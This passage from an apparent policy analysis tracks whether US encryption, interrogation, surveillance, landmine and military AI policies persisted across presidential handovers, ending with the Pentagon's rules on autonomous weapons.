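| Clipper chip, 1993–96 | Phones with spare keys | The market | Buyers, and companies that feared losing sales abroad |
| Key recovery, 1996–99 | Spare keys as a condition of export | The White House, before Congress could act | Software companies and their allies in the House |
| Wiretap bill, 2010–15 | Readable internet messages | Inside the administration | The White House and other agencies |
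| San Bernardino, 2016 | Software to help unlock a phone | In court, before a ruling on appeal | Apple, and then an outside company that made its help unnecessary |
| Decryption bills, 2016–20 | A general duty to decrypt | Before any committee vote | Congress, with no push from Obama's White House in 2016 |

Cryptographers had no formal veto at any of these steps, but they had influence through others, as when Blaze's discovery gave Clipper's opponents a practical argument. Opponents could block the general rule the FBI wanted by winning at any one step.

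### Scoring the case

In this section, "power" means any legal ability to make companies keep their products readable by the government, as well as the export controls on encryption. "Limits" means the rules on what officials may demand, chiefly CALEA's exemption for encryption.

| Handover | Agency preference | Power | Limits | Log of later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, George H. W. Bush to Clinton | Kept | Kept | No specific rule yet | 1994: CALEA. 1996: Clipper abandoned. 1996–2000: export rules loosened |
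| 2001, Clinton to George W. Bush | Kept, on thin evidence | Kept | Kept | – |
| 2009, Bush to Obama | Kept | Kept | Kept | 2015: administration decides against a bill. 2016: San Bernardino |
| 2017, Obama to Trump | Kept | Kept | Kept | 2019–20: Barr's campaign |
| 2021, Trump to Biden | Kept | Kept | Kept | December 2024: CISA recommends end-to-end encryption |
| 2025, Biden to Trump | Kept, on thin evidence | Kept | Kept | July 2026: Hawley announces that the Senate's defense bill includes the STOP CSAM Act |

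The 1993 mark for power is borderline. Clinton announced Clipper within the one-year window, but the government adopted it as a standard two weeks after the window closed, and its use was voluntary. The evidence for the 2001 mark for preference is weak because the Justice Department did not ask for spare encryption keys after September 11, when Congress would have approved almost any request. The evidence for 2025 is mostly a lack of public statements, along with a split between the FBI and CISA that began before the change of administration.

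This case has the most uniform scorecard of the four, but it does not show agencies getting their way. The FBI wanted access at each handover and lacked it a year later. "Kept" therefore means that the FBI continued to request access (under preference) and continued to be refused it (under power).

### When a company has to build the power

Section 702 and encryption involve many of the same companies and some of the same agencies, but with opposite results. Under Section 702, the government can direct a provider to hand over messages that the provider is able to read. End-to-end encryption removes that ability, so the government would have to make the provider redesign its product. The government's thirty-year preference for access is weak evidence of what policy will be when private firms control the technology and no law requires them to change it.

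The lack of a US law requiring access to encrypted data matters as much as private ownership. Phone companies were also private, but CALEA made them rebuild their networks. Apple has resisted both the US and British governments, but only Britain had a statute written for the purpose, and Apple withdrew a security feature only there. Companies may also yield without a law. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan to fully encrypt iCloud backups after the FBI objected, although Reuters could not establish that the objection was the reason. Apple introduced full encryption as an optional setting in December 2022.

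For each thing an agency wants, a forecaster should ask whether the agency can do it alone, whether a company would have to build or allow it, and whether the government can compel that company. The answers will also matter for the limits AI companies set on military use. The record on encryption supports different forecasts for the FBI and Congress. The FBI will probably keep asking for access to encrypted messages, whoever is president. But sixteen Congresses have ended since January 1993, under both parties, and none has required companies to make those messages readable.

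## Policies that were reversed: interrogation, bulk phone records and landmines

The four policies covered so far are a poor basis for estimating how often policies last, because they are famous partly for having lasted. Suppose 100 policies went through a change of administration and 60 survived. If half of the survivors became well known but only a tenth of the other 40 did, a reader would have heard of 30 policies that survived and four that ended. The survival rate would appear to be 88% instead of 60%.

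The political scientist Barbara Geddes described the same error in 1990. Studies of a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, had suggested that repressing labor unions helps growth. The link largely disappeared when Geddes examined many more developing countries.

A fair estimate of how often policies are reversed would need a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every national security directive in force on an inauguration day, and many of those are classified. Adding known reversals by hand can't supply that rate, but comparing them with lasting policies can show how the two groups differed, for instance in the legal instrument behind them. Doctors make the same kind of comparison when they study 50 people who have a disease and 50 who don't. They may find out what the sick people had been exposed to, but not how common the disease is.

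### Coercive interrogation

After September 11 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad, known as black sites. From August 2002 it interrogated some of them with methods that Justice Department lawyers had approved. Interrogators slammed prisoners into walls, kept some awake for up to 180 hours and waterboarded three, pouring water over their covered faces to make them feel they were drowning. In its 2014 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee counted 119 prisoners and found that the CIA had used these methods on at least 39 of them. It concluded that the methods were not an effective way to get information. The CIA disputed that conclusion.

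The CIA's interrogation program had shrunk long before Obama took office. The agency last waterboarded a prisoner in March 2003. In 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners and held the military, but not the CIA, to the Army's interrogation manual. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2006 that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions covered the conflict with al-Qaeda, and in September Bush moved 14 CIA prisoners to Guantánamo. The CIA used its harsher methods for the last time in November 2007 and held no prisoners after April 2008. Bush still wanted to keep the harsher methods available, and in March 2008 he vetoed a bill that would have bound the CIA to the Army manual. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, also opposed that restriction.

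On January 22, 2009, his second full day in office, Obama ordered the CIA to close its prisons and limited interrogations by every agency to the methods in the Army manual. Leon Panetta, his choice for CIA director, told senators that he would ask the president for more authority if a bomb were about to go off and those methods were not enough, but no such request is publicly known.

In 2015 Congress turned the order into law. John McCain, a Republican whom North Vietnam had tortured as a prisoner of war, sponsored the provision with Dianne Feinstein, and the Senate adopted it 78 to 21 as part of the annual defense bill. The provision limits interrogators to the methods in the Army manual, with an exception for law enforcement agencies such as the FBI. The Pentagon can revise the manual, but it can't add anything that involves using or threatening force.

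Trump promised in February 2016 to bring back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse". In his first week in office, newspapers published a draft order that would have revoked Obama's order and started a review of whether to reopen the black sites. Trump never signed it. He said in a television interview that week that torture worked, but that he would defer to his defense secretary, James Mattis, and his CIA director, Mike Pompeo. Mattis had told him that a pack of cigarettes and a couple of beers got better results than torture, and Pompeo had assured senators that he would not restart the old interrogation methods.

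Trump faced both a legal ban and a reluctant CIA, so his retreat doesn't show which would have been enough to make him break his promise. The 2015 law is the more obvious explanation, since it would have remained in force even if he had signed the draft. The CIA's reluctance followed years of scrutiny. The Justice Department had investigated its interrogators, without bringing charges over the program, and the Senate had published a damning account of their work. Even Hayden said in 2016 that a president who wanted somebody waterboarded had better bring his own bucket. In January 2025, Pete Hegseth, who had defended waterboarding as a television commentator, told senators at his confirmation hearing that it was illegal.

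### Bulk phone records

From October 2001 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 the surveillance court approved the program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that all call records were relevant because some would turn out to be. Analysts started from a suspicious number and followed its contacts three steps out. If everybody in the chain had called 40 people, one suspect could lead analysts to more than 65,000 others.

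Obama inherited the bulk phone records program in 2009 and kept it without telling the public. From March to September of that year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court made the NSA get approval for individual searches, after learning that the agency had broken the court's rules. The court then restored the old procedure.

On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* published a secret court order to the phone company Verizon, the first of Edward Snowden's leaks. Officials said NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 plots. When senators pressed for details, the agency's deputy director could name only one case in which the phone records had come close to being decisive.

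The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a man who sent money to al-Shabaab, but he was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the five members concluded that the program was illegal. Defenders replied that the records also let investigators rule out American accomplices after an attack abroad, a benefit that counting foiled plots would not measure.

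Six days before the report came out, Obama had announced that the NSA would need court approval for each search and could follow contacts only two steps out. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the program. The section expired on June 1, and the next day Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection. Phone companies kept the data, and the NSA could request the records of a particular suspect and of contacts up to two steps away. The intelligence chiefs had endorsed this approach in 2014.

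The replacement did not last either. In 2017 it gave the NSA 534 million call records, though there were only 40 targets. In 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting three years of records because the companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. By early 2019 it had stopped using the system, but that August the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, asked Congress to make the authority permanent. The oversight board found in 2020 that the replacement had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. An agency may keep asking for a legal power after dropping the program that used it, which is a reason to treat such requests as imperfect evidence of what agencies need.

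The authority expired in March 2020 when Congress failed to agree on a renewal, and the 2024 surveillance law did not restore it. Snowden had exposed the phone records program and Section 702 in the same week, but Congress ended only the one for which officials could show almost no results.

### Landmines

An antipersonnel mine goes off when a person steps on it or comes near it. Older "persistent" mines can stay live for decades. Newer mines destroy themselves after a set time, and a backup disables any that fail to explode. Critics doubt that the mechanism is reliable. In comments collected in the Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Landmine Policy*, Matthew Breay Bolton of Pace University says that clearance teams have to treat even self-destructing mines as live.

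Clinton stopped most American use of persistent mines in 1996 but did not sign the 1997 treaty banning all antipersonnel mines, arguing that it would prevent US forces from using them in Korea's demilitarized zone. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) explains that Bush decided in 2004 to give up persistent mines everywhere after 2010. His policy still let US forces use self-destructing mines anywhere, and presidents since then have repeatedly reversed one another on whether to allow this.

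The rules come from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014), the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020), the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) and a memo Hegseth signed on December 2, 2025 (Department of War, 2025).

| | Obama, 2014 | Trump, 2020 | Biden, 2022 | Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where forces may use antipersonnel mines | Korea only | Anywhere, if self-destructing | Korea only | Anywhere, if self-destructing |
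| New production | Banned | Allowed, if self-destructing | Banned | Allowed, if self-destructing |
| Existing stocks | Destroy all not needed for Korea | Destroy old persistent mines | Destroy all not needed for Korea | Destroy only inoperable or unsafe mines |
| Supplying other countries | No help with anything the treaty bans, except in Korea | Only as US law allows | Banned, except for clearance or destruction | Only as US law allows |
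| Joining the treaty | A goal | Not a goal | A goal | Not a goal |

Both Trump policies let US regional commanders approve the use of mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and inform the secretary afterward. A Pentagon official who was asked in 2020 what would count as exceptional answered that war is exceptional.

The December 2025 memo copies whole paragraphs from the 2020 one, including most of its military argument that mines slow a larger enemy while tying up fewer American troops. The policy is interim, and Hegseth asked for a permanent one within 90 days, or by early March 2026. After that date, *Understanding Landmines*, from the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, still described the memo as current policy.

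The Pentagon's preference hardly changed. In 2020 the White House justified lifting Obama's landmine limits by citing the department's judgment that the limits could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage". In April 2021, under Biden, a Pentagon spokesman said the 2020 policy stood and the mines remained vital. Two days later Biden's ambassador to the United Nations said the president intended to roll the policy back. Roque reported in *Pentagon's 2020 landmine policy set to stay for now* that the Army was meanwhile going ahead with buying new mines. Responsible Statecraft (2022) attributes the Pentagon's position to the armed forces not wanting to give up a weapon under outside pressure, even one they barely use.

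In November 2024 Biden approved sending self-destructing antipersonnel mines to Ukraine to slow Russian infantry, although his own policy barred such transfers, as Mutalov (2024) explained in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*. He agreed to a second batch twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*.

The changes have had little visible effect on what the US military does. A specialist told CBS News that American forces last used antipersonnel mines in Afghanistan in 2002. In March 2026, mines that appeared to be American turned up near villages in Iran, but the published images showed only anti-vehicle mines, which neither the treaty nor Biden's policy covered. The Gator system that scatters them is also designed to drop antipersonnel mines, and Human Rights Watch asked which types the United States had used in its *Letter to Secretary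 Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026). If Gator dropped both kinds, it would be the first known use of antipersonnel mines that the 2025 change made permissible.

Of the policies compared here, landmine policy is the closest match to the rules on autonomous weapon systems. The executive branch limits both types of weapon through its own policy, which for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, and both can strike a person without anyone deciding to attack that particular person. The Army is now combining the two technologies. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) describes a driverless truck that laid two minefields without human help in May 2026. Its dispenser can spread up to 960 mines over about 32 acres.

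Landmines are an imperfect precedent for military autonomy. More than 160 countries have joined the treaty against antipersonnel mines, and US troops have barely used the mines in two decades, so a president who gives them up loses little military capability. The armed forces are still expanding their use of autonomy, so agencies would probably resist a ban on it more strongly.

### Scoring the three cases

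A "kept" mark for a program that had already ended means that it was still gone a year later.

| Case and handover | Agency preference | Power | Limits | Log of later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation, 2009 | Reversed, on thin evidence | Reversed | Reversed | 2015: limits become law |
| Interrogation, 2017, 2021 and 2025 | Kept | Kept | Kept | – |
| Phone records, 2009 | Kept | Kept | Kept | 2013: leak. 2015: bulk collection banned |
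| Phone records, 2017 | Kept | Kept | Kept | 2019: NSA drops the replacement. 2020: authority lapses |
| Phone records, 2021 and 2025 | Kept, on thin evidence | Kept | Kept | – |
| Landmines, 2009 | Kept | Kept | Kept | 2014: use limited to Korea |
| Landmines, 2017 | Kept | Kept | Kept | 2020: limits lifted |
| Landmines, 2021 | Kept | Kept | Kept | 2022: limits restored. 2024: mines sent to Ukraine |
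| Landmines, 2025 | Kept | Kept | Reversed | – |

The 2009 marks for interrogation are close judgments. The CIA had not used the harsher methods for 14 months, so Obama withdrew the authority to use them more than he ended an active program. Hayden, Bush's CIA director, wanted the authority and Panetta, Obama's, didn't ask for it, but this difference may reflect the two presidents' preferences more than the agency's.

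These three policies are in the sample because they were reversed, but only two of the twelve combinations of policy and handover show a reversal within a year. Counting whole presidencies gives seven reversals (one on interrogation, two on phone records and four on landmines), so the one-year window misses five. Trump's first administration took three years to lift Obama's limits on mines, and Biden took 17 months to restore them. Trump's second administration needed only ten months to lift them again, probably because it could copy the 2020 text.

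Of the three policies, only those on interrogation and landmines changed because a new president wanted something different. The phone records program and its replacement ended mid-presidency because of a leak, a court ruling, an expiry date and the NSA's disappointing results.

### Did reversals written into law last longer?

Congress wrote the reversals on interrogation and bulk phone records into law, and both have held. The landmine rules, which rested on presidential directives and Pentagon memos, were reversed under each of the last four presidencies. Obama's interrogation order was never the only barrier to a successor who opposed it, because Congress passed the interrogation law in 2015, before Trump took office. Had it been, Trump could have revoked it by signing the draft order of January 2017.

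The comparison has a serious flaw, because the cases differ in what the agencies wanted as well as in the legal instrument used. By the time Congress acted, the CIA had stopped coercive interrogation and the intelligence chiefs had accepted the end of bulk collection, whereas the Pentagon never stopped wanting mines. Either difference could explain the whole pattern, and three cases are too few to show which one does. Encryption helps a little, because the exemption in the 1994 wiretap law has survived the FBI's long campaign for access, which suggests that a statute can hold even when an agency dislikes it.

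Laws may also last because Congress tends to pass them when the argument is mostly over. The interrogation rule got 78 votes in the Senate, but landmine policy never had that level of agreement. Three months after Biden announced his policy, the senior Republicans on the armed services and foreign affairs committees wrote to the administration questioning it and asking how commanders could get waivers to use mines outside Korea. Those same members would have opposed a bill to make Biden's limits permanent, so the lack of a statute partly reflects the disagreement that made the policy unstable.

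Presidents can also loosen limits they set themselves. Biden banned the transfer of mines, then made an exception for Ukraine 29 months later, which did not require a vote in Congress.

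## Military AI programs since 2014

Military AI policy has been steadier than landmine policy, which changed under every recent president even though the Pentagon's view of mines did not. Each administration since 2014 has added programs to the ones it inherited, and its successor has usually continued the work under a new name or a different office.

The table lists the main programs. Most of the dollar figures are amounts officials planned or requested, which can be far more than they spent. Replicator's figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

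| Program | Who started it | Money | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Offset, 2014 | Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel, under Obama | $18 billion planned over five years | Trump's Pentagon dropped the name but kept funding the technologies |
| Project Maven, 2017 | Deputy Secretary Robert Work, under Trump | Contract worth up to $480 million in 2024, raised to about $1.3 billion in 2025 | Biden and Trump each expanded it |
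| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2018 | Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan, under Trump | About $1.7 billion planned over six years | Biden's Pentagon merged it into a larger office in 2022, which Trump's kept |
| Replicator, 2023 | Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, under Biden | $300 million requested for 2023, $200 million approved for 2024, $500 million requested for 2025 | Trump's Pentagon moved it to two new groups |
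| AI company contracts, 2025 | The office created in 2022, under Trump | Up to $200 million for each of four companies | – |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, under Trump | Start-up money depends on a bill Congress has not passed | Due to open by October 1, 2027 |

### From the Third Offset to a joint AI center

An "offset" is a technical advantage meant to make up for an enemy's larger forces. The Pentagon counts nuclear weapons in the 1950s as its first offset, and precision weapons and stealth aircraft, developed from the 1970s, as its second. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the search for a third in November 2014, with China and Russia in mind. His deputy, Robert Work, ran the effort and expected the advantage to come mainly from autonomous machines and software that helps people make decisions faster.

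Robert Work, Obama's deputy defense secretary, stayed on for six months under Trump and signed the memo creating Project Maven in April 2017. Maven is therefore hard to attribute to one administration. Trump's 2018 defense strategy no longer mentioned offsets but committed the Pentagon to investing broadly in autonomy and AI.

Maven began because drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Its staff had people label objects in old footage and trained image-recognition software on the labels. The software marked likely vehicles, buildings and people in new footage for an analyst to check. The first version sorted objects into 38 classes, and by December 2017 analysts were using it against the Islamic State. Google worked on the early software but chose in 2018 not to renew its contract.

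The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was supposed to spread AI tools across the armed forces, starting with jobs like predicting when helicopters would need repair. In December 2021, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered its merger with the Pentagon's data and software teams. The merged organization, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, opened on February 1, 2022.

By then Maven had grown from video analysis into a wider system. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, shows detections, satellite images and intelligence reports on one map. Staff use it to send possible targets for approval and match them with weapons. An official at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg in 2024 that image-recognition software had helped find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. In May 2024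 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract that extended the system to thousands of users at five regional and other major commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

### Replicator and its target

Hicks announced Replicator on August 28, 2023. The goal was to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships and missiles. The systems had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. One of the first choices was AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it.

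Replicator's deadline fell in August 2025, under Trump. In June, Hegseth had told Congress that the program had made "enormous strides", as quoted by Responsible Statecraft. But former officials said troops had received only hundreds of systems. T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase, told a Brookings Institution panel that his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" and put thousands more on contract, which he counted as a success (DefenseScoop, *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger*, 2025). The drones were still coming off the assembly line when he left that summer.

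The exact number of drones is classified, so outsiders can't tell how far the program fell short or whether it later caught up. The Washington Times (2025) reports that supporters argue its more important purpose was to teach the Pentagon to buy new technology faster. That is much harder to check than a count of drones, for which Hicks had set a public target.

Trump's Pentagon dropped the Replicator name but kept the work, splitting it between two organizations. In August 2025, Hegseth gave the program's second phase, on shooting down enemy drones, to a new task force. The Pentagon later told The Washington Times that the rest had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) within Special Operations Command.

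### The second Trump administration

In June and July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build trial versions of AI tools for military and office work. The Biden administration had created the office, which in Biden's last weeks as president set up a team to bring in this kind of AI. Each company's contract had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million when OpenAI's was signed.

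That November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, cut its list of priority technologies from 14 to six but kept applied AI, according to the University of Arizona.

Hegseth issued an AI strategy in January 2026 that set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". According to the War Department, these include AI-powered swarms, software agents that help manage battles and faster conversion of intelligence into weapons. Staff also got access to commercial AI models through a site called GenAI.mil. Swarms and faster decisions had been aims of the Third Offset too, but language models that all staff could use were new.

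In April, the Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million in 2026 (DefenseScoop (2026)). Much of the increase may be relabeling, since a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. The 2026 figure was also less than half what Biden's Pentagon had sought for Replicator in 2025, although the counter-drone work had moved elsewhere by then.

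Nearly all of the new money depends on budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending measures by a simple majority (Inside Government Contracts (2026)). By June, Senate appropriators were doubtful about another reconciliation bill, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*. Their own draft added $3 billion for DAWG to the regular defense budget, a little over 5% of what the Pentagon had requested for it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The committee did not object to drones but wanted steady annual funding, arguing that one-time infusions of cash would not be enough. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so a bill that relies on Republican votes alone has only weeks left to pass.

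### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new command, AutoWarCom, to put the military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star officer. It would have "service-like authorities" (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), which would presumably let it buy equipment and train people much as the Army or Navy does. Hegseth cited Ukraine, where soldiers and engineers adapt drones to the enemy's countermeasures. Each service will add its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

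The idea did not come from Hegseth alone. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed letting the Pentagon create a command for robotic and autonomous systems (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*). In April Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had set up a smaller command, also called the Autonomous Warfare Command.

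A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the new command. In a memo of November 30 its leaders set these dates, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

- December 4, 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services how to set up careers in robotics.
- December 31, 2026: consult Congress on the command's legal powers.
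- January 7, 2027: send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander.
- October 1, 2027: reach "initial operational capability", the point at which the command can begin work.

*Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the command needs a law and that its start-up money depends on the same doubtful reconciliation bill. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation would get the command started, but a later secretary could undo it far more easily than a law.

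### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, in an operation it called Epic Fury. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. His statement gave little detail about how the military used AI in the campaign.

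*The Washington Post* reported in March that the Maven system, working with Anthropic's Claude model, had proposed targets and ranked them by importance. Central Command hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds. Planners had presumably prepared many of these targets in advance, so the pace does not show how long anyone spent checking each one.

The most serious allegation concerns a strike that hit a girls' school in the town of Minab on the first day. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, many of them pupils. Critics asked whether AI had picked the building. *The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and had traced the error to outdated data on the site, which was once part of a neighboring naval base. Outdated data can mislead a human planner just as easily, so this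 finding does not support the claim that software chose the school. It also does not rule out that software passed the old entry along faster than anyone could check it.

A congressional hearing on September 16 addressed that possibility. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is about the approval process, so it holds whatever happened at Minab. A person who approves a target has a real choice only if they have time to examine the evidence for it.

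### Announced and actual adoption

Maven spread without a well-known adoption target. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using it, a Pentagon official said at a conference (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The number of users is a loose measure because it counts officers choosing targets together with those checking budgets, and Maven now reportedly supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Still, growing from thousands of users to 100,000 in a little over two years is real adoption.

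Replicator fell short even though it had a target, a deadline and the personal attention of the Pentagon's second-ranking official. Part of the reason is probably that drones are harder to scale than software. Adding a user to existing software costs little, while every extra drone needs parts, a factory slot, a trained operator and somewhere to store it. The Pentagon already had trouble putting AI into use in 2023, when it had more than 800 unclassified AI projects, many still in testing. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said then that it was struggling to adopt even the previous generation of AI (Bajak 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

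Counting announcements would therefore have led a forecaster to expect too much from drones too soon, while treating Replicator's failure as typical would have led them to underestimate Maven. Contract ceilings and budget requests are the least reliable guides, judging by OpenAI's $2 million and the Senate's $3 billion. The numbers of deliveries and users are better guides, but the Pentagon publishes them selectively, and figures announced at conferences are more likely to be flattering.

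### Scoring the case

The scores cover agency preference and power. There is no score for 2009, before these programs began.

| Handover | Agency preference | Power | Log of later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Obama to Trump | Kept | Changed in detail | 2018: joint AI center |
| 2021, Trump to Biden | Kept | Kept | 2022: center merged into a larger office. 2023: Replicator. 2024: AI helps find targets in Iraq and Syria |
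| 2025, Biden to Trump | Kept | Changed in detail | 2026: AI tools in the Iran war; new command announced |

The change in 2017 was Maven, which analysts first used in the field a month before the window closed. In 2021 the merged office opened 12 days after the window closed, so it did not count. The 2025 mark reflects the larger Maven contract, the new AI suppliers and the transfer of Replicator. All of these changes enlarged or reorganized the military's use of AI. The scoring rule has no mark for growth, so "changed in detail" covers the gain here as well as the loss of scope in the NSA's surveillance in 2017.

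The evidence on preference is best for 2017, because Work made the same case for AI under both presidents. For 2025 it comes mostly from political appointees. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) provides the strongest item, reporting that in June 2026 the Pentagon would have considered cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if the reconciliation bill failed. A stated willingness to sacrifice other weapons reveals more than a request for more of everything, which requires an agency to give up nothing. But it was only a statement, and the services that own those weapons may not share that willingness.

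### A stable preference, or a technology anyone would buy?

Military AI programs may have grown under both parties for a simpler reason than lasting agency preferences. AI improved enormously between 2014 and 2026, rivals were buying it, and the war in Ukraine showed what cheap drones could do. Perhaps any government with the money would have done the same. Poland, whose politics and agencies differ from America's, signed a contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). That fits this explanation but isn't an independent test of it, because Poland chose a product that the American military had spent years developing and proving, and an ally has its own reasons to use the same system.

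Replicator is more useful here. If the Pentagon had been responding only to results, the missed deadline might have reduced its interest, just as poor results led the NSA to drop its replacement phone records program. Instead, the next administration moved Replicator to a new group and asked for far more money. That looks like a preference that persists despite poor results. Supporters of the technology explanation can reply that Replicator failed at buying drones, which is not evidence against the drones themselves, and that the Pentagon kept finding reasons to want them in the war in Ukraine.

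The two explanations would predict different outcomes only if the technology disappointed for years or a president tried to stop the programs. Neither has happened. Trump, in both terms, and Biden took office without promising to cut back military AI, so there has been no case in which the agencies wanted it and the White House did not.

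## Government limits on military AI since 2012

The rules on military AI have come mostly from the executive branch, which also runs the programs. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, under Obama in November 2012 and revised it under Biden in January 2023. In October 2024, Biden signed NSM-25, a memorandum on AI across the national security agencies. Trump replaced that memorandum on June 5, 2026 with NSPM-11, which also ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. Congress has mostly added reporting requirements, though in 2026 senators tried to write some of the limits into law.

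### Which weapons the directive covers

The latest published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether an operator must select their targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

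The same drone circling over a valley can be semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive, depending on how its operator uses it. If the operator picks out one tank and the drone steers itself into it, the drone is semi-autonomous, however much software it uses on the way. If the operator tells it to hit any tank of a certain model that it finds there, it is autonomous, because the directive does not accept a model of tank as a specific group. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

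The directive does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed drones, mines (which a separate landmine policy covers) or anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion is probably the most important today. The Maven Smart System proposes targets for people to approve but does not fire weapons, so the directive presumably doesn't govern it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, the US government called the word flexible and argued that no single level of judgment suits every situation. Commanders can exercise this judgment before launch. For example, a commander who sends a drone into an area that holds only enemy armor may have exercised enough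 judgment, even if nobody approves each strike.

Some of the rules around this phrase are more concrete. Operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop the attack or ask an operator for more input.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop" for every attack, though many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Pentagon has added to the confusion. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official who said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive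 defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further human action.

### Testing and senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-ranking officer, review the design. They check that it allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that the developers have a testing plan and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
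2. The developers test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. If it uses AI, they must look for unexpected behavior and confirm that they can quickly reprogram it.
3. Before troops get the weapon, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman check the test results, the training and a final legal review.
4. After that, the service that owns the weapon monitors it. A substantial change in its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings, or in the enemy's expected countermeasures, can send it back to the first step.

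The directive's testing standard requires developers to reduce the chance of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and the directive states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk.

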